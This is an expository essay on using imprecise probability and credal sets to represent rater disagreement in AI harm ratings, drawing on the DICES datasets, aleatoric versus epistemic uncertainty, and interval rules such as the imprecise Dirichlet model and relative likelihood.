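# Imprecise probability and rater disagreement about harmful AI outputs

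## Harm ratings, disagreement and the two kinds of uncertainty

Imprecise probability theory represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have long used it when the evidence seems too limited to justify an exact probability. More recently, machine learning researchers have also used it, partly to handle labels on which people disagree. Harm ratings are one example. They are judgements of whether an AI model's output, such as a chatbot's reply, is safe or unsafe, and people who read the same reply under the same instructions often rate it differently.

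Developers depend on these ratings at nearly every stage. They write a safety policy that defines which outputs count as harmful, and raters apply it to outputs one at a time. According to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the labels then become training data, supply the reward signal that steers a model during training, and go into the tests developers use to evaluate a model. Developers also use labelled outputs to train guardrail models, which are separate classifiers that check a chatbot's replies for harmful content. Language models now do some of the rating, and they also disagree.

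### What a majority vote discards

A rating task usually sends each item to three to five raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) notes that dataset makers commonly merge the answers into one label before they release the data. They usually merge by majority vote, and later users of the data can't see whether the raters disagreed.

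With panels this small, the merged label depends partly on chance. If 60% of all possible raters would call a reply unsafe, a random panel of five will still have a majority for "safe" about 32% of the time.

A majority vote also hides how close it was. Wang and Chau (2026) point out in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* that unanimity and deep division can produce the same label. In an example with three labels from Kohli (2026), *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, 100 raters split 62, 25 and 13, and a model that learns from majority labels receives only the label chosen by the 62. One remedy is the soft label, which keeps the disagreement by recording the shares themselves (0.62, 0.25, 0.13). However, Wang and Chau observe that a soft label does not show which other distributions the evidence leaves plausible. For example, shares of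 0.6 and 0.4 look the same whether five people voted or five hundred.

Oesterling and colleagues also object that majority voting treats all disagreement alike. Some disagreement is rater error, as when the instructions ask for a judgement of the chatbot's reply alone and a rater judges the whole exchange. Some comes from policy ambiguity, for example when a rule against "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a lesson can quote it. The rest is value pluralism, where raters understand the rule but disagree about what is harmful. Rater error calls for quality control, ambiguity for clearer wording, and pluralism for some deliberation about whose views should count. A majority vote does none of this and may silence the minority. The line between ambiguity and pluralism is not sharp, because whoever rewrites an ambiguous rule often has to choose between values.

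### The DICES-350 dataset

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents DICES-350, one of the few datasets with enough ratings per item to show what a panel of five raters misses. DICES-350 is built from 350 adversarial conversations of at most five turns each, in which people were told to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe answer. The raters judged the chatbot's last reply.

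The team recruited 123 raters in the United States, who each rated every conversation, a design that Pandita and colleagues describe as rare. The team then removed 19 raters for signs of low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, or 36,400 in all.

Raters answered sixteen questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, each with "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". Aroyo and colleagues combined each rater's answers into one overall label for the conversation. A single "Yes" made the label "unsafe". If there was no "Yes" but at least one "Unsure", the label was "unsure", and it was "safe" only if every answer was "No". By this rule, just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

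The team reports a high number of disagreements over individual conversations. The pooled figures do not show this, because they would be consistent with a dataset in which everyone agreed about every conversation and a third of the conversations were plainly bad. Agreement varied between demographic groups too. A trust-and-safety expert also labelled each conversation, and the expert's label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of them. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. Adding crowd raters would not close this gap, because with 104 votes per conversation the crowd's majority is already fairly stable in most cases.

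DICES-990, a larger sister dataset, has at least 58 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from raters in India and the United States. Kohli used it to study how much a small panel captures. He trained a text classifier on the shares of "safe" and "unsafe" ratings among a random subset of each conversation's raters, and measured the improvement over training on majority labels. When he measured how closely the classifier matched the shares, three raters per conversation gave 90% of the improvement that 58 raters gave. When he measured how well it told disputed conversations from undisputed ones, three raters gave 62%. With twenty raters, the figures were 97% and 90%. Kohli calls this analysis exploratory, but he also found in his main experiments, on a different task, that a few votes give a fair idea of what most people think and a much poorer one of where people are divided.

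### Two kinds of uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers commonly distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails. They can look the word up in a dictionary, but have no comparable way to find out how the coin will land. The paper also borrows an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, and on another day estimate it at 20% but be quite unsure of that figure for lack of data.

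In harm ratings, the counterpart of the coin is an output's label distribution, which is the share of a reference population that would give the output each label under stated instructions. The reference population is the people whose judgements the ratings should describe. With only two labels, the unsafe share, written θ, describes the whole distribution. In DICES-350, the 104 ratings of a conversation estimate its label distribution for whatever population the raters represent, under a rule that counts a rating as unsafe if any of its sixteen answers is "Yes". The same conversation would have a different label distribution for a population of trust-and-safety experts, or for the same population under a more lenient rule.

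Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the next label that would remain even if we knew the label distribution exactly. If 60% of the population would label an output "unsafe" (θ = 0.6) and the next rater is drawn at random, the best possible forecast is a 60% chance of "unsafe", and collecting more ratings will not improve it. Disagreement between people here plays the role that chance plays in a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what the label distribution is, and more ratings do reduce it.

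Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that someone who must decide now, on the evidence available, may not need to know which kind of uncertainty they face. The distinction matters once they can postpone the decision or look for more information. A developer who is unsure about an output can pay for another fifty ratings. These are worth the money if the uncertainty is epistemic, but mostly wasted if the new raters will split in the same proportions as the earlier ones.

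### Credal sets and their geometry

A single probability distribution cannot represent both kinds of uncertainty. A classifier that outputs "60% unsafe" allows for chance, but it "pretends precise knowledge" of the chances, as Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker put it in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Imprecise probability replaces the single distribution with what the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set, a set of distributions that are all candidates for the true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one exact probability distribution and the committee as a whole represents one person's beliefs.

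In a classic small example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, depending on the mixture. The credal set contains one distribution for each possible mixture.

A credal set gives each event a lower probability, which is the smallest probability that any member assigns to it, and an upper probability, which is the largest. (Strictly, these are the infimum and the supremum, but some member of a closed set attains each of them.) Credal sets are usually also convex, which means that any weighted average of two members is a member. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a finite list of distributions generates such a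 set, the extremes always occur at distributions on the list, which makes the bounds easy to compute.

Suppose three distributions over the labels safe, unsafe and unsure generate a credal set: (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The lower and upper probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4 for "unsafe", and 0.1 and 0.2 for "unsure". The upper probability of "unsafe or unsure" is 0.5, less than the 0.6 obtained by adding the two labels' upper probabilities, because no distribution in the set gives both labels their highest probability. This 0.5 equals 1 minus the lower probability of "safe", and the same relation holds between any event and its complement in every credal set.

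With three labels, every distribution can be drawn as a point in a triangle, called a simplex, with one label at each corner. At a corner everybody gives the same label, and at the centre each label gets a third. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) uses this picture to show three situations. A single point represents a label distribution known exactly. A region inside the triangle represents partial knowledge. The three distributions above, for example, are the corners of a small triangle near the middle of the side that joins "safe" and "unsafe". The entire simplex, called the vacuous set, represents complete ignorance. Ellsberg's urn, drawn the same way with colours for labels, is a straight line across the triangle, because the share of red is fixed and the split between the other two colours is unknown.

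With two labels, the triangle shrinks to a line from 0 to 1, and a credal set becomes an interval for θ whose ends are the lower and upper probability of "unsafe". The full interval from 0 to 1 represents complete ignorance, whereas θ = 0.5 means that the population splits evenly, a strong claim that takes many ratings to support. Hüllermeier and colleagues warn in general terms against confusing the two.

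Javanmardi and colleagues give the standard reading of these pictures, in which aleatoric uncertainty is higher the closer the set lies to the centre, and epistemic uncertainty is higher the larger the set is. González-García and colleagues similarly distinguish the randomness inside each distribution from the extent of the set. They add that the members of a set differ in how much randomness they contain, so aleatoric uncertainty is itself a range unless the set is a single point. For example, an interval for θ from 0.5 to 0.9 contains both an even split and something near consensus.

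### Three outputs

An invented example makes the difference concrete. Three outputs of a chatbot have gone to raters with the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

- Output A: 3 of 5 raters call it unsafe.
- Output B: 60 of 100 raters call it unsafe.
- Output C: 5 of 5 raters call it unsafe.

A majority vote labels all three "unsafe". Soft labels separate C from the other two but give A and B the same 0.6. The evidence for A and B has the same balance, meaning the way it points, but differs in what philosophers call its weight, meaning how much of it there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists weight and balance among the features of a body of evidence that may call for different responses.

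B's hundred votes carry much more weight than A's five. If the true unsafe share were only 0.3, so that most people found the output acceptable, five random raters would still split three to two for "unsafe" about 13% of the time, so A's votes hardly rule out a share that low. With the same share, a hundred random raters would produce exactly B's sixty "unsafe" votes less than once in a billion tries. A credal set can represent this difference with a wide interval for A and a narrow one around 0.6 for B, though the widths depend on the rule that turns votes into intervals. Output C was rated "unsafe" unanimously, but also by only five raters. If its true share were 0.6, five random raters would all vote "unsafe" about 8% of the time, so C may be no less disputed than B.

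So far the standard reading fits A and B well. Their sets are in roughly the same place but differ in size, which is consistent with people seeming equally divided over both and with our knowing this much better for B. But this reading treats a population of raters like an urn. An urn has a definite composition before anyone draws from it, whereas the share of people who would call an output harmful changes with the wording of the policy and with who is asked.

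The word "reducible" is also unclear on closer inspection, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman admit. In their example, two classes of data points overlap, which looks like aleatoric uncertainty, but a second measurement of each point separates the classes and removes the uncertainty. Knowing who the rater is might likewise remove uncertainty about a harm rating. Hüllermeier and colleagues question whether it is useful to split total uncertainty into two amounts at all, since an agent who knows nothing about a distribution also does not know how random it is. Some ways of building the set also let disagreement determine its size. Under the rule that Wang and Chau use, A and B would both receive the interval from 0.6 to 1, even though B has ninety-five more votes.

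For harm ratings, it is an open question whether the position and size of a credal set can separate disagreement that would remain even with full knowledge from ignorance of how people would judge an output.

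## What the "true distribution" of harm judgements could be

The members of a credal set must be candidates for something. With Ellsberg's urn, the target is the actual mixture of marbles. The target is less obvious for output B, which 60 of 100 raters called unsafe. It might be the one correct label, which some of the raters missed. It might be the share of a population that would call the output unsafe, as assumed so far. Or it might be the verdict that follows from the developer's written policy, if the policy implies one. DICES-350 has data relevant to all three in its expert labels, crowd ratings and questions about policy breaches.

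### One correct label

Many people who work with ratings assume that every output is either safe or unsafe, and that raters sometimes mislabel it. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic model of this kind in 1979, for medical records in which clinicians note different answers from the same patient. With two labels, each rater has two unknown error rates, one for calling safe outputs unsafe and one for the reverse. An algorithm starts from provisional labels, such as the majority votes, and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then recomputes the labels, giving more weight to raters with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The algorithm doesn't require the correct labels in advance, but the model assumes that they exist and that raters make their mistakes independently of one another.

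On these assumptions, an output's label can be almost certain even when raters disagree a great deal about it. Suppose that each rater is right 60% of the time and that "safe" and "unsafe" start out equally likely. Each "unsafe" vote then multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 1.5, and each "safe" vote divides them by 1.5. Output A, with three "unsafe" votes and two "safe" ones, ends at odds of 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. Output B has twenty more "unsafe" votes than "safe" ones, which gives odds of about 3,300 to 1. The small doubt that remains is epistemic, because the correct label is not a matter of chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a method with the same structure, version space learning, in which the true answer always has probability 0 or 1 and data only eliminate candidates.

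The usual picture of a credal set is awkward if each output has one correct label, because the true distribution then puts all its probability on that label and θ is either 0 or 1. A narrow interval around 0.6 cannot contain the true value, however many people voted. It could still express someone's degrees of belief about the label, but that is a different use of the set. The smallest convex set that includes both 0 and 1 is the whole interval between them. Researchers also disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty there is when exactly two such candidate distributions are left. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, points out that there is a lot if we measure how much the candidates differ, and almost none if we count how many are left.

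The assumption of a correct label is most plausible where facts settle the question, as with the DICES questions on whether a conversation contains theories that are demonstrably false or outdated, and whether it could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, a pharmacologist can be right even if a hundred laypeople disagree. But the laypeople will tend to make the same mistake, so their errors are not independent and the odds of 3,300 to 1 mean very little.

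Independent errors can also mislead anyone who treats the votes as the truth. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) show in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that a classifier trained on error-prone labels learns the true rate plus the rate of false alarms minus the rate of misses. Suppose 10% of some class of outputs are unsafe, and raters mislabel 20% of the safe outputs and 20% of the unsafe ones. They will then label about 26% of the outputs "unsafe", 8% correctly and 18% as false alarms. More labels of the same quality would make the 26% estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

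The more serious objection is that raters can understand both the output and the question and still differ. Dawid and Skene's algorithm estimates raters' reliability from their agreement with one another. If a minority of raters consistently finds a certain kind of joke demeaning, the algorithm will give them high error rates, much as it would careless raters. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) lists average agreement with other raters as one simple measure of reliability, which has the same drawback. Neither method can show that the majority was right, because both assume that a right answer exists. Using an expert's label avoids relying on the majority, but when the dispute is over values, it is unclear why the expert's should prevail.

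### A share of a population

Defining θ as the share of raters who judge an output unsafe does not require a correct label. The aleatoric uncertainty is about which rater comes next, and the raters need not be undecided. If θ is 0.6, sixty per cent of them may be quite sure that the output is unsafe and the rest quite sure that it is not.

Vasilakes and colleagues take roughly this view. They count disagreement among reliable and confident raters as aleatoric uncertainty inherent in the item, and treat unreliability and low confidence as measurement noise. Some credal methods build the same view into their training. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses labels for annotator disagreement to train the part of its model that estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Even if that part learns to predict disagreement well, this is not evidence that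 the disagreement is irreducible.

The population share is appealing because we could, in principle, find it by asking everyone, without needing a theory of ethics. But we would have to say who "everyone" is. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) objects that people who train models on soft labels assume the ratings match those of the eventual users and contain no errors.

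The first assumption is hard to meet even with a careful dataset. For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in twelve groups defined by age and ethnicity. Of the 104 raters they kept, 49 belonged to Generation Z, the youngest age group, and 25 were white. The design is sensible for comparing groups, but the pooled share is not an estimate for American adults. A developer who wants that estimate has to reweight the votes or recruit other people.

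How raters understand the question also matters. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied 5,372 comments that raters left on AI-generated images, and found that the guidelines influenced both which images raters flagged and how they justified it. Raters also cited distorted faces, poor image quality and mismatches between an image and its prompt. Some "unsafe" votes may therefore be reactions to something the developer never meant to ask about.

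### A share of judges and a chance of harm

Even a perfectly measured θ only describes opinions, so a θ of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the output will hurt someone. If a chatbot gives instructions for a bomb that could not work, nearly everyone may call the reply unsafe although the bomb would injure nobody. For the dangerous dose of medicine, θ may be low and the chance of injury high. That chance depends on who reads the reply, what they do next and how their bodies respond, and a poll of raters is at best indirect evidence of these things.

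The two numbers are the same in one special case. The harm must be the reader's own reaction (such as taking offence), the raters must report their own reactions, and future readers must come from the same population as the raters. The share of raters who take offence is then also the chance that a randomly chosen reader will.

However, raters often have other people in mind. Wang and colleagues asked 637 raters how harmful they found each image themselves and how harmful others would find it. The raters consistently gave higher scores for others. One image showed a sleeping man covered in red paint, and some commenters thought people would mistake the paint for blood. An "unsafe" vote of this sort is closer to a forecast of others' reactions than to a report of the rater's own. The overall DICES label is even further from a chance of injury, since a rater who answers "Yes" only to a question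 about promoting brands, celebrities or products still labels the conversation unsafe.

### The correct application of a policy

A developer who has written a safety policy may simply want raters to apply it, rather than to judge what is truly harmful or report their own opinions. On this view, any case the policy settles has a right answer, and a rater who gives a different one has made a mistake.

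Policies do not settle every case. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of raters who must say whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American who knows the word as an affectionate name for fans of the Green Bay Packers football team may answer "No", while a Dutch rater who knows it as a slur from the Second World War may answer "Yes". Guerdan and colleagues call an instruction ambiguous if it does not single out one interpretation, and vague if it does not specify a cutoff. They replace the single correct label with the set of all answers that are correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. For the Cheesehead sentence, the set contains both "Yes" and "No".

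This affects how developers score a model that does the rating. Suppose a policy leaves 20% of the test items open and the model picks the minority answer on half of those. Scoring against majority labels marks it wrong on 10% of the items, although those answers were defensible. In an experiment with synthetic data, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual scoring underestimated performance by more as the proportion of open items grew. They suggest treating items with low agreement as open, but they call this a heuristic. A split like B's could equally come from a clear rule that many raters misread.

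Imprecise probability cannot distinguish an open case from an unknown one. If both labels are correct, the smallest convex set that contains them is again the full interval from 0 to 1, which is also the vacuous set that represents complete ignorance. Yet someone could know everything about the policy, the output and the raters and still find the case open. If the policy's author had an answer in mind but didn't write it down, our uncertainty is epistemic, and we can ask. But if the author never thought of such a case, there is no answer to find until somebody decides.

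Applying a policy correctly may also be the wrong goal. Guerdan and colleagues mention a rule that counts a comment as derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. This gives every case a definite answer, but if the list is badly chosen, many of the answers will be silly. And when a rule is unclear, someone still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable, which brings back the dispute over whose judgement counts.

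Output B's sixty votes look quite different depending on which of these targets we choose:

| Target | What the votes are | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct label | Error-prone measurements of one fact | None | Whether the label is "safe" or "unsafe"; very little if errors are independent |
| The unsafe share | A sample of a population's judgements | The draw of the next rater, with a chance of about 0.6 | Where θ lies, roughly between 0.5 and 0.7 |
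| The verdict of the policy | Attempts to apply a rule | None | What the rule implies; if it leaves the case open, that openness fits neither column |

Only the unsafe share gives the standard picture of a credal set.

### What counts as chance depends on what we know

Even for the unsafe share, the disagreement is irreducible only if we know nothing about the next rater. If we have seen how that rater judged similar outputs, we may be able to predict their vote fairly well.

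A formula called the law of total variance shows how much this can change. Write a vote Y as 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". Its variance is θ(1 − θ), which is 0.24 when θ = 0.6. Now let Z stand for something we could learn about the rater. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Z)] + Var(E[Y | Z]).

The first term on the right is the average variance that remains after we learn Z, and the second is the variance that Z explains. Suppose the population consists of two equally large groups, whose shares of unsafe ratings are 0.9 and 0.3. The variances within the groups are 0.09 and 0.21, which average 0.15. The difference between the groups adds 0.09, for a total of 0.24. Learning a rater's group therefore removes three eighths of the variance that had looked irreducible. If instead every rater has a firm view that we know, no variance remains.

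Gruber and colleagues apply this formula to variables missing from a dataset, such as the annotator's identity. They point out that the part explained by Z is aleatoric for someone who cannot observe Z and epistemic for someone who can. They also note that learning Z can increase the uncertainty in individual cases. For example, if one group were evenly split over output B, the judgement of a rater from that group would have a variance of 0.25, slightly more than the 0.24 for a rater we know nothing about.

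To use the extra information, we also have to estimate each rater's tendencies, which takes many ratings from the same person. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding features to a model tends to reduce aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model then needs more data.

Even a coin toss is random only to someone with limited information. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. In *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had already defined an uncertainty as epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote their view that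 the distinction is unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that reducibility also depends on which data we can collect. In Young's example, the label we want to predict equals a hidden bit, but every training label is the result of a fair coin toss independent of that bit. The usual measure classes all the uncertainty about the label we want to predict as epistemic, because knowing the bit would remove it. More training data cannot reduce this uncertainty, but one observation of the right kind would remove it. Young uses this example to prove that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is incompatible with the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that disappears with more training data.

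Something similar can happen with harm ratings if the target is a correct label. Suppose a reply describes a mixture of household chemicals, and laypeople can only guess whether it is toxic. Their votes will split about evenly however many we collect, while one reliable toxicologist can give us the answer. Recruiting more people at random is a poor way to find one. Young shows that a sample of *n* is almost useless unless at least about one in *n* observations is of the informative kind. If one rater in a thousand is a toxicologist, a random panel of a hundred has less than a 10% chance of including one.

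### Why a relative distinction is still useful

The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is not arbitrary. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend it on practical grounds, because sorting the uncertainties within a model shows which ones could be reduced. Their second, less obvious reason is that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another.

The two groups with unsafe shares of 0.9 and 0.3 illustrate this. If the reference population is an equal mixture of both, the next random rater has a 60% chance of voting "unsafe", and about sixty of a hundred such raters will do so. Suppose instead that the groups live in different countries and the developer will release the chatbot in only one of them, with both equally likely. The chance that the next rater in that country votes "unsafe" is still 60%, but a hundred raters there will cast either about ninety "unsafe"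 votes or about thirty. Each vote is evidence of which country it is, and therefore of how the other raters will vote. A single probability for the next vote cannot distinguish the two situations, but a credal set can, with the single point 0.6 for the known mixture and the interval from 0.3 to 0.9 for the unknown country.

Critics of the distinction in machine learning also keep a similar one. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" for several quantities that can differ, including the spread of the data and the uncertainty that would remain after training on unlimited data. These two differ for Output B if we assume that it has a correct label, since its votes are widely spread but there is hardly any doubt about the answer. The paper would replace the old terms with "reducible" and "irreducible" uncertainty, which are well defined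 once we specify how bad each error is, how we learn from data and how we collect it. Since nobody has unlimited data, it recommends estimating how much a limited number of further observations would reduce uncertainty.

For a harm rating, this means stating the reference population, the instructions, how the developer chooses raters and what the developer will know about each rater. Suppose the target is the share of a stated population that would rate an output unsafe, the developer draws raters at random and knows nothing else about them, and the true share is near 0.6 for outputs A and B. Fifty more ratings would cut the standard error of the estimated share, its typical sampling error, from about 0.22 to 0.07 for A, but only from 0.05 to 0.04 for B. The developer should spend the money on ratings for A. To find out whether the chemicals in B are toxic or what a clause of the policy means,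 the developer should ask a toxicologist or the author of the policy.

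## Credal sets computed from vote counts

Suppose the developer wants to estimate θ, the share of a stated population that would judge an output unsafe, and treats the raters as a random sample from that population. Two well-known rules turn *k* "unsafe" votes out of *n* into an interval for θ, but only one of them gives a wider interval when the vote is divided.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

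A Bayesian statistician starts from a prior distribution, which expresses beliefs about θ before any votes come in, and updates it as they do. With two labels the usual choice is a beta distribution, the simplest case of the Dirichlet distribution. It has two settings: *t* is the value of θ the statistician expects beforehand, and *s* is how firmly they hold to it. After the votes, the expected value of θ is

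(k + st) / (n + s).

This is also the probability that the next randomly chosen rater votes "unsafe". The prior works like *s* imaginary votes, of which a fraction *t* are "unsafe". Setting *s* = 2 and *t* = 1/2 makes every value of θ equally likely before any votes are counted. Output A's three "unsafe" votes out of five then give 4/7, or 0.57.

Someone who knows nothing about the output has no reason to prefer one value of *t* to another. Walley (1996) therefore proposed keeping them all. His imprecise Dirichlet model fixes *s* and lets *t* take every value between 0 and 1. The lowest result comes from making all the imaginary votes "safe" and the highest from making them all "unsafe", which gives the interval

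[k / (n + s), (k + s) / (n + s)].

Before anyone has voted, this is the vacuous set from 0 to 1. With *s* = 2, output A gets [0.43, 0.71], B gets [0.59, 0.61] and C gets [0.71, 1]. The width is *s*/(*n* + *s*), so for a fixed *s* it depends only on the number of votes. A and C have five votes each, so both have a width of 0.29, although the raters split over A and agreed about C.

Walley's main example is a bag of marbles in unknown colours. Six draws give one red marble, and with *s* = 2 the probability that the next one is red lies between 1/8 and 3/8. These bounds are the same whether the possible colours are listed as "red" and "other" or as "red", "blue" and "green". With a single uniform prior, the probability depends on the list, which matters for harm ratings because developers choose the labels. If the rating form for output A had also offered "unsure" and nobody had picked it, a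 uniform prior over the three labels would put the chance of another "unsafe" vote at 0.50 instead of 0.57. The imprecise Dirichlet model gives [0.43, 0.71] with two labels or three.

### The dispute over *s*

Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, describes *s* as the number of observations it takes to halve the interval's initial width. If *s* is close to 0, the interval narrows too fast, and five unanimous votes for output C would make it practically certain that the whole population agrees. If *s* is enormous, the votes barely change the interval. Bernard wants *s* to be large enough for the interval to include the results from the standard Bayesian priors. With two labels, *s* = 1 covers most of them and *s* = 2 also covers the uniform prior. A separate argument for *s* = 1 is that the model's limits for predictions then agree with the confidence limits of non-Bayesian statistics.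 Bernard suggests 1 or 2 and calls the problem "not settled yet".

Other ways of choosing *s* have not settled its value either. According to *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test* (2014), a frequent choice is the value at which a single observation halves the imprecision. For votes this gives *s* = 1, but for the paper's problem, which compares two samples, it gives about 0.41. To estimate how often several backup components fail together, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly treated *s* as a learning speed in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) and found values from 1 to 10 reasonable. With *s* = 10, output A's interval would be [0.20, 0.87].

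The choice of *s* can also change a person's decision. Cattaneo (2013), in *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods*, considers a bet at odds of 4 to 1 after six successes in seven trials. The interval for another success is [0.75, 0.88] with *s* = 1 and [0.67, 0.89] with *s* = 2. A bettor who picks the side with the better worst case will bet on success when *s* = 1 and on failure when *s* = 2. Cattaneo concludes that choosing *s* is no less arbitrary than choosing a single prior.

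For harm ratings, the dispute over *s* matters most when there are few votes. Output B's interval is about 0.01 wide with *s* = 1 and 0.02 with *s* = 2. Changing *s* never changes which of two outputs has the wider interval, so a developer who only wants to find the outputs with the weakest evidence can ignore the dispute and count the votes.

### Relative likelihood

The other rule uses no prior. The likelihood of θ is the probability of the observed votes under θ, which is θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for votes in a particular order. It is highest when θ equals the observed share *k*/*n*. Dividing each likelihood by this maximum gives the relative likelihood, and the credal set contains every θ whose relative likelihood is at least a threshold α.

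The votes on output A are most probable at θ = 0.6. They are 38% as probable at θ = 0.3 and only 2% as probable at θ = 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 keeps 0.3 and discards 0.1. The full interval at that threshold is about [0.20, 0.92] for A, [0.50, 0.69] for B and [0.68, 1] for C.

In *Likelihood-Based Naive Credal Classifier*, Antonucci and Cattaneo (2011) offered a rule of this kind as an alternative to the imprecise Dirichlet model. Antonucci, Cattaneo and Corani (2011) compared the two in a talk the same year. A threshold of 1 leaves only the best estimate, as *s* = 0 does, and a threshold of 0 leaves every distribution, as an infinite *s* does. Like *s*, the threshold is a choice, but it's easier to interpret. In large random samples, a threshold of 0.15 gives roughly a 95% confidence interval.

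If the threshold is too high, the interval can exclude the true share. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Mohr and colleagues, 2025), which uses the rule to train classifiers that predict credal sets, gives an example of ten draws from a process with a true share of 0.5. The observed share is 0.6, and the interval at a threshold of 0.9 excludes 0.5. Lowering the threshold makes the interval more likely to contain the true share but less informative.

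Under this rule, the interval's width depends on both the number of raters and how they split. A's interval is more than twice as wide as C's, although both have the same number of votes. The contrast is greater with a hundred votes, where the width is 0.02 for a unanimous output and 0.19 for a 60–40 split. If 60% of raters say "unsafe", it takes about 35 votes for the interval to become as narrow as C's is after five.

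The variance of an observed share is θ(1 − θ)/*n*, so a share near one half is harder to estimate than a share near 0 or 1. But θ(1 − θ) is also the variance of a single vote, one of the usual measures of aleatoric uncertainty. Both components therefore depend on the same quantity, and the epistemic one rises with disagreement by construction. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) builds measures of both components on credal sets from relative likelihood. When such sets are computed from votes, any measure of epistemic uncertainty that grows with the width of the set will tend to be higher for disputed outputs, even when every output has the same number of raters.

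Wang and Chau go further in this direction. Their rule uses the share of the most popular label as a lower bound and lets the remaining probability go to any label, so the width equals the share of votes for all other labels. Output C therefore gets a single point after only five votes. They assume, but do not show, that the set contains the true distribution. This is a strong assumption under random sampling. If θ is 0.6, a hundred raters will produce more than sixty "unsafe" votes about 46% of the time, and the interval will then start above the true share.

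| Output | "Unsafe" votes | Imprecise Dirichlet, *s* = 2 | Relative likelihood, α = 0.15 | Wang and Chau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 | [0.43, 0.71] | [0.20, 0.92] | [0.60, 1] |
| B | 60 of 100 | [0.59, 0.61] | [0.50, 0.69] | [0.60, 1] |
| C | 5 of 5 | [0.71, 1] | [0.68, 1] | 1 |

### What the cleaner rule gives up

The imprecise Dirichlet model comes closest to separating the balance of the votes from their number. Its interval's position follows the balance, and its width depends only on the number. However, the interval bounds the probability of the next vote rather than giving a range of plausible values for θ, and its width measures only how much the choice of prior still matters.

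If θ is 0.6, the interval from five random votes contains it about 60% of the time, and the interval from a hundred votes only about 16%. The interval contains θ less often with more votes because its width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, while the typical sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. No single value of *s* can fix this, because matching the widths from relative likelihood would require an *s* of about 13 for output A, 23 for B and 2 for C.

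Each prior in the set leads to a whole distribution over θ, not just an expected value, so the model can give a range for θ itself. For output B, the central 95% intervals of the most extreme distributions together cover about [0.49, 0.70], close to the interval from relative likelihood. But the width of this range depends on how divided the votes are.

The width of the interval is independent of disagreement when we forecast the next vote, but not in general. A developer might instead ask whether most of the population would call an output unsafe, meaning that θ is above 0.5. Under the imprecise Dirichlet model with *s* = 2, the probability of this is between 0.34 and 0.89 for output A, and between 0.89 and 1 for C. Both outputs have the same number of votes, but A's interval is five times as wide. In a more extreme example, adapted from Bernard, none of a hundred raters calls an output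 unsafe. The probability that more than one person in a thousand would do so is then between 0 and 0.90, even with *s* = 1.

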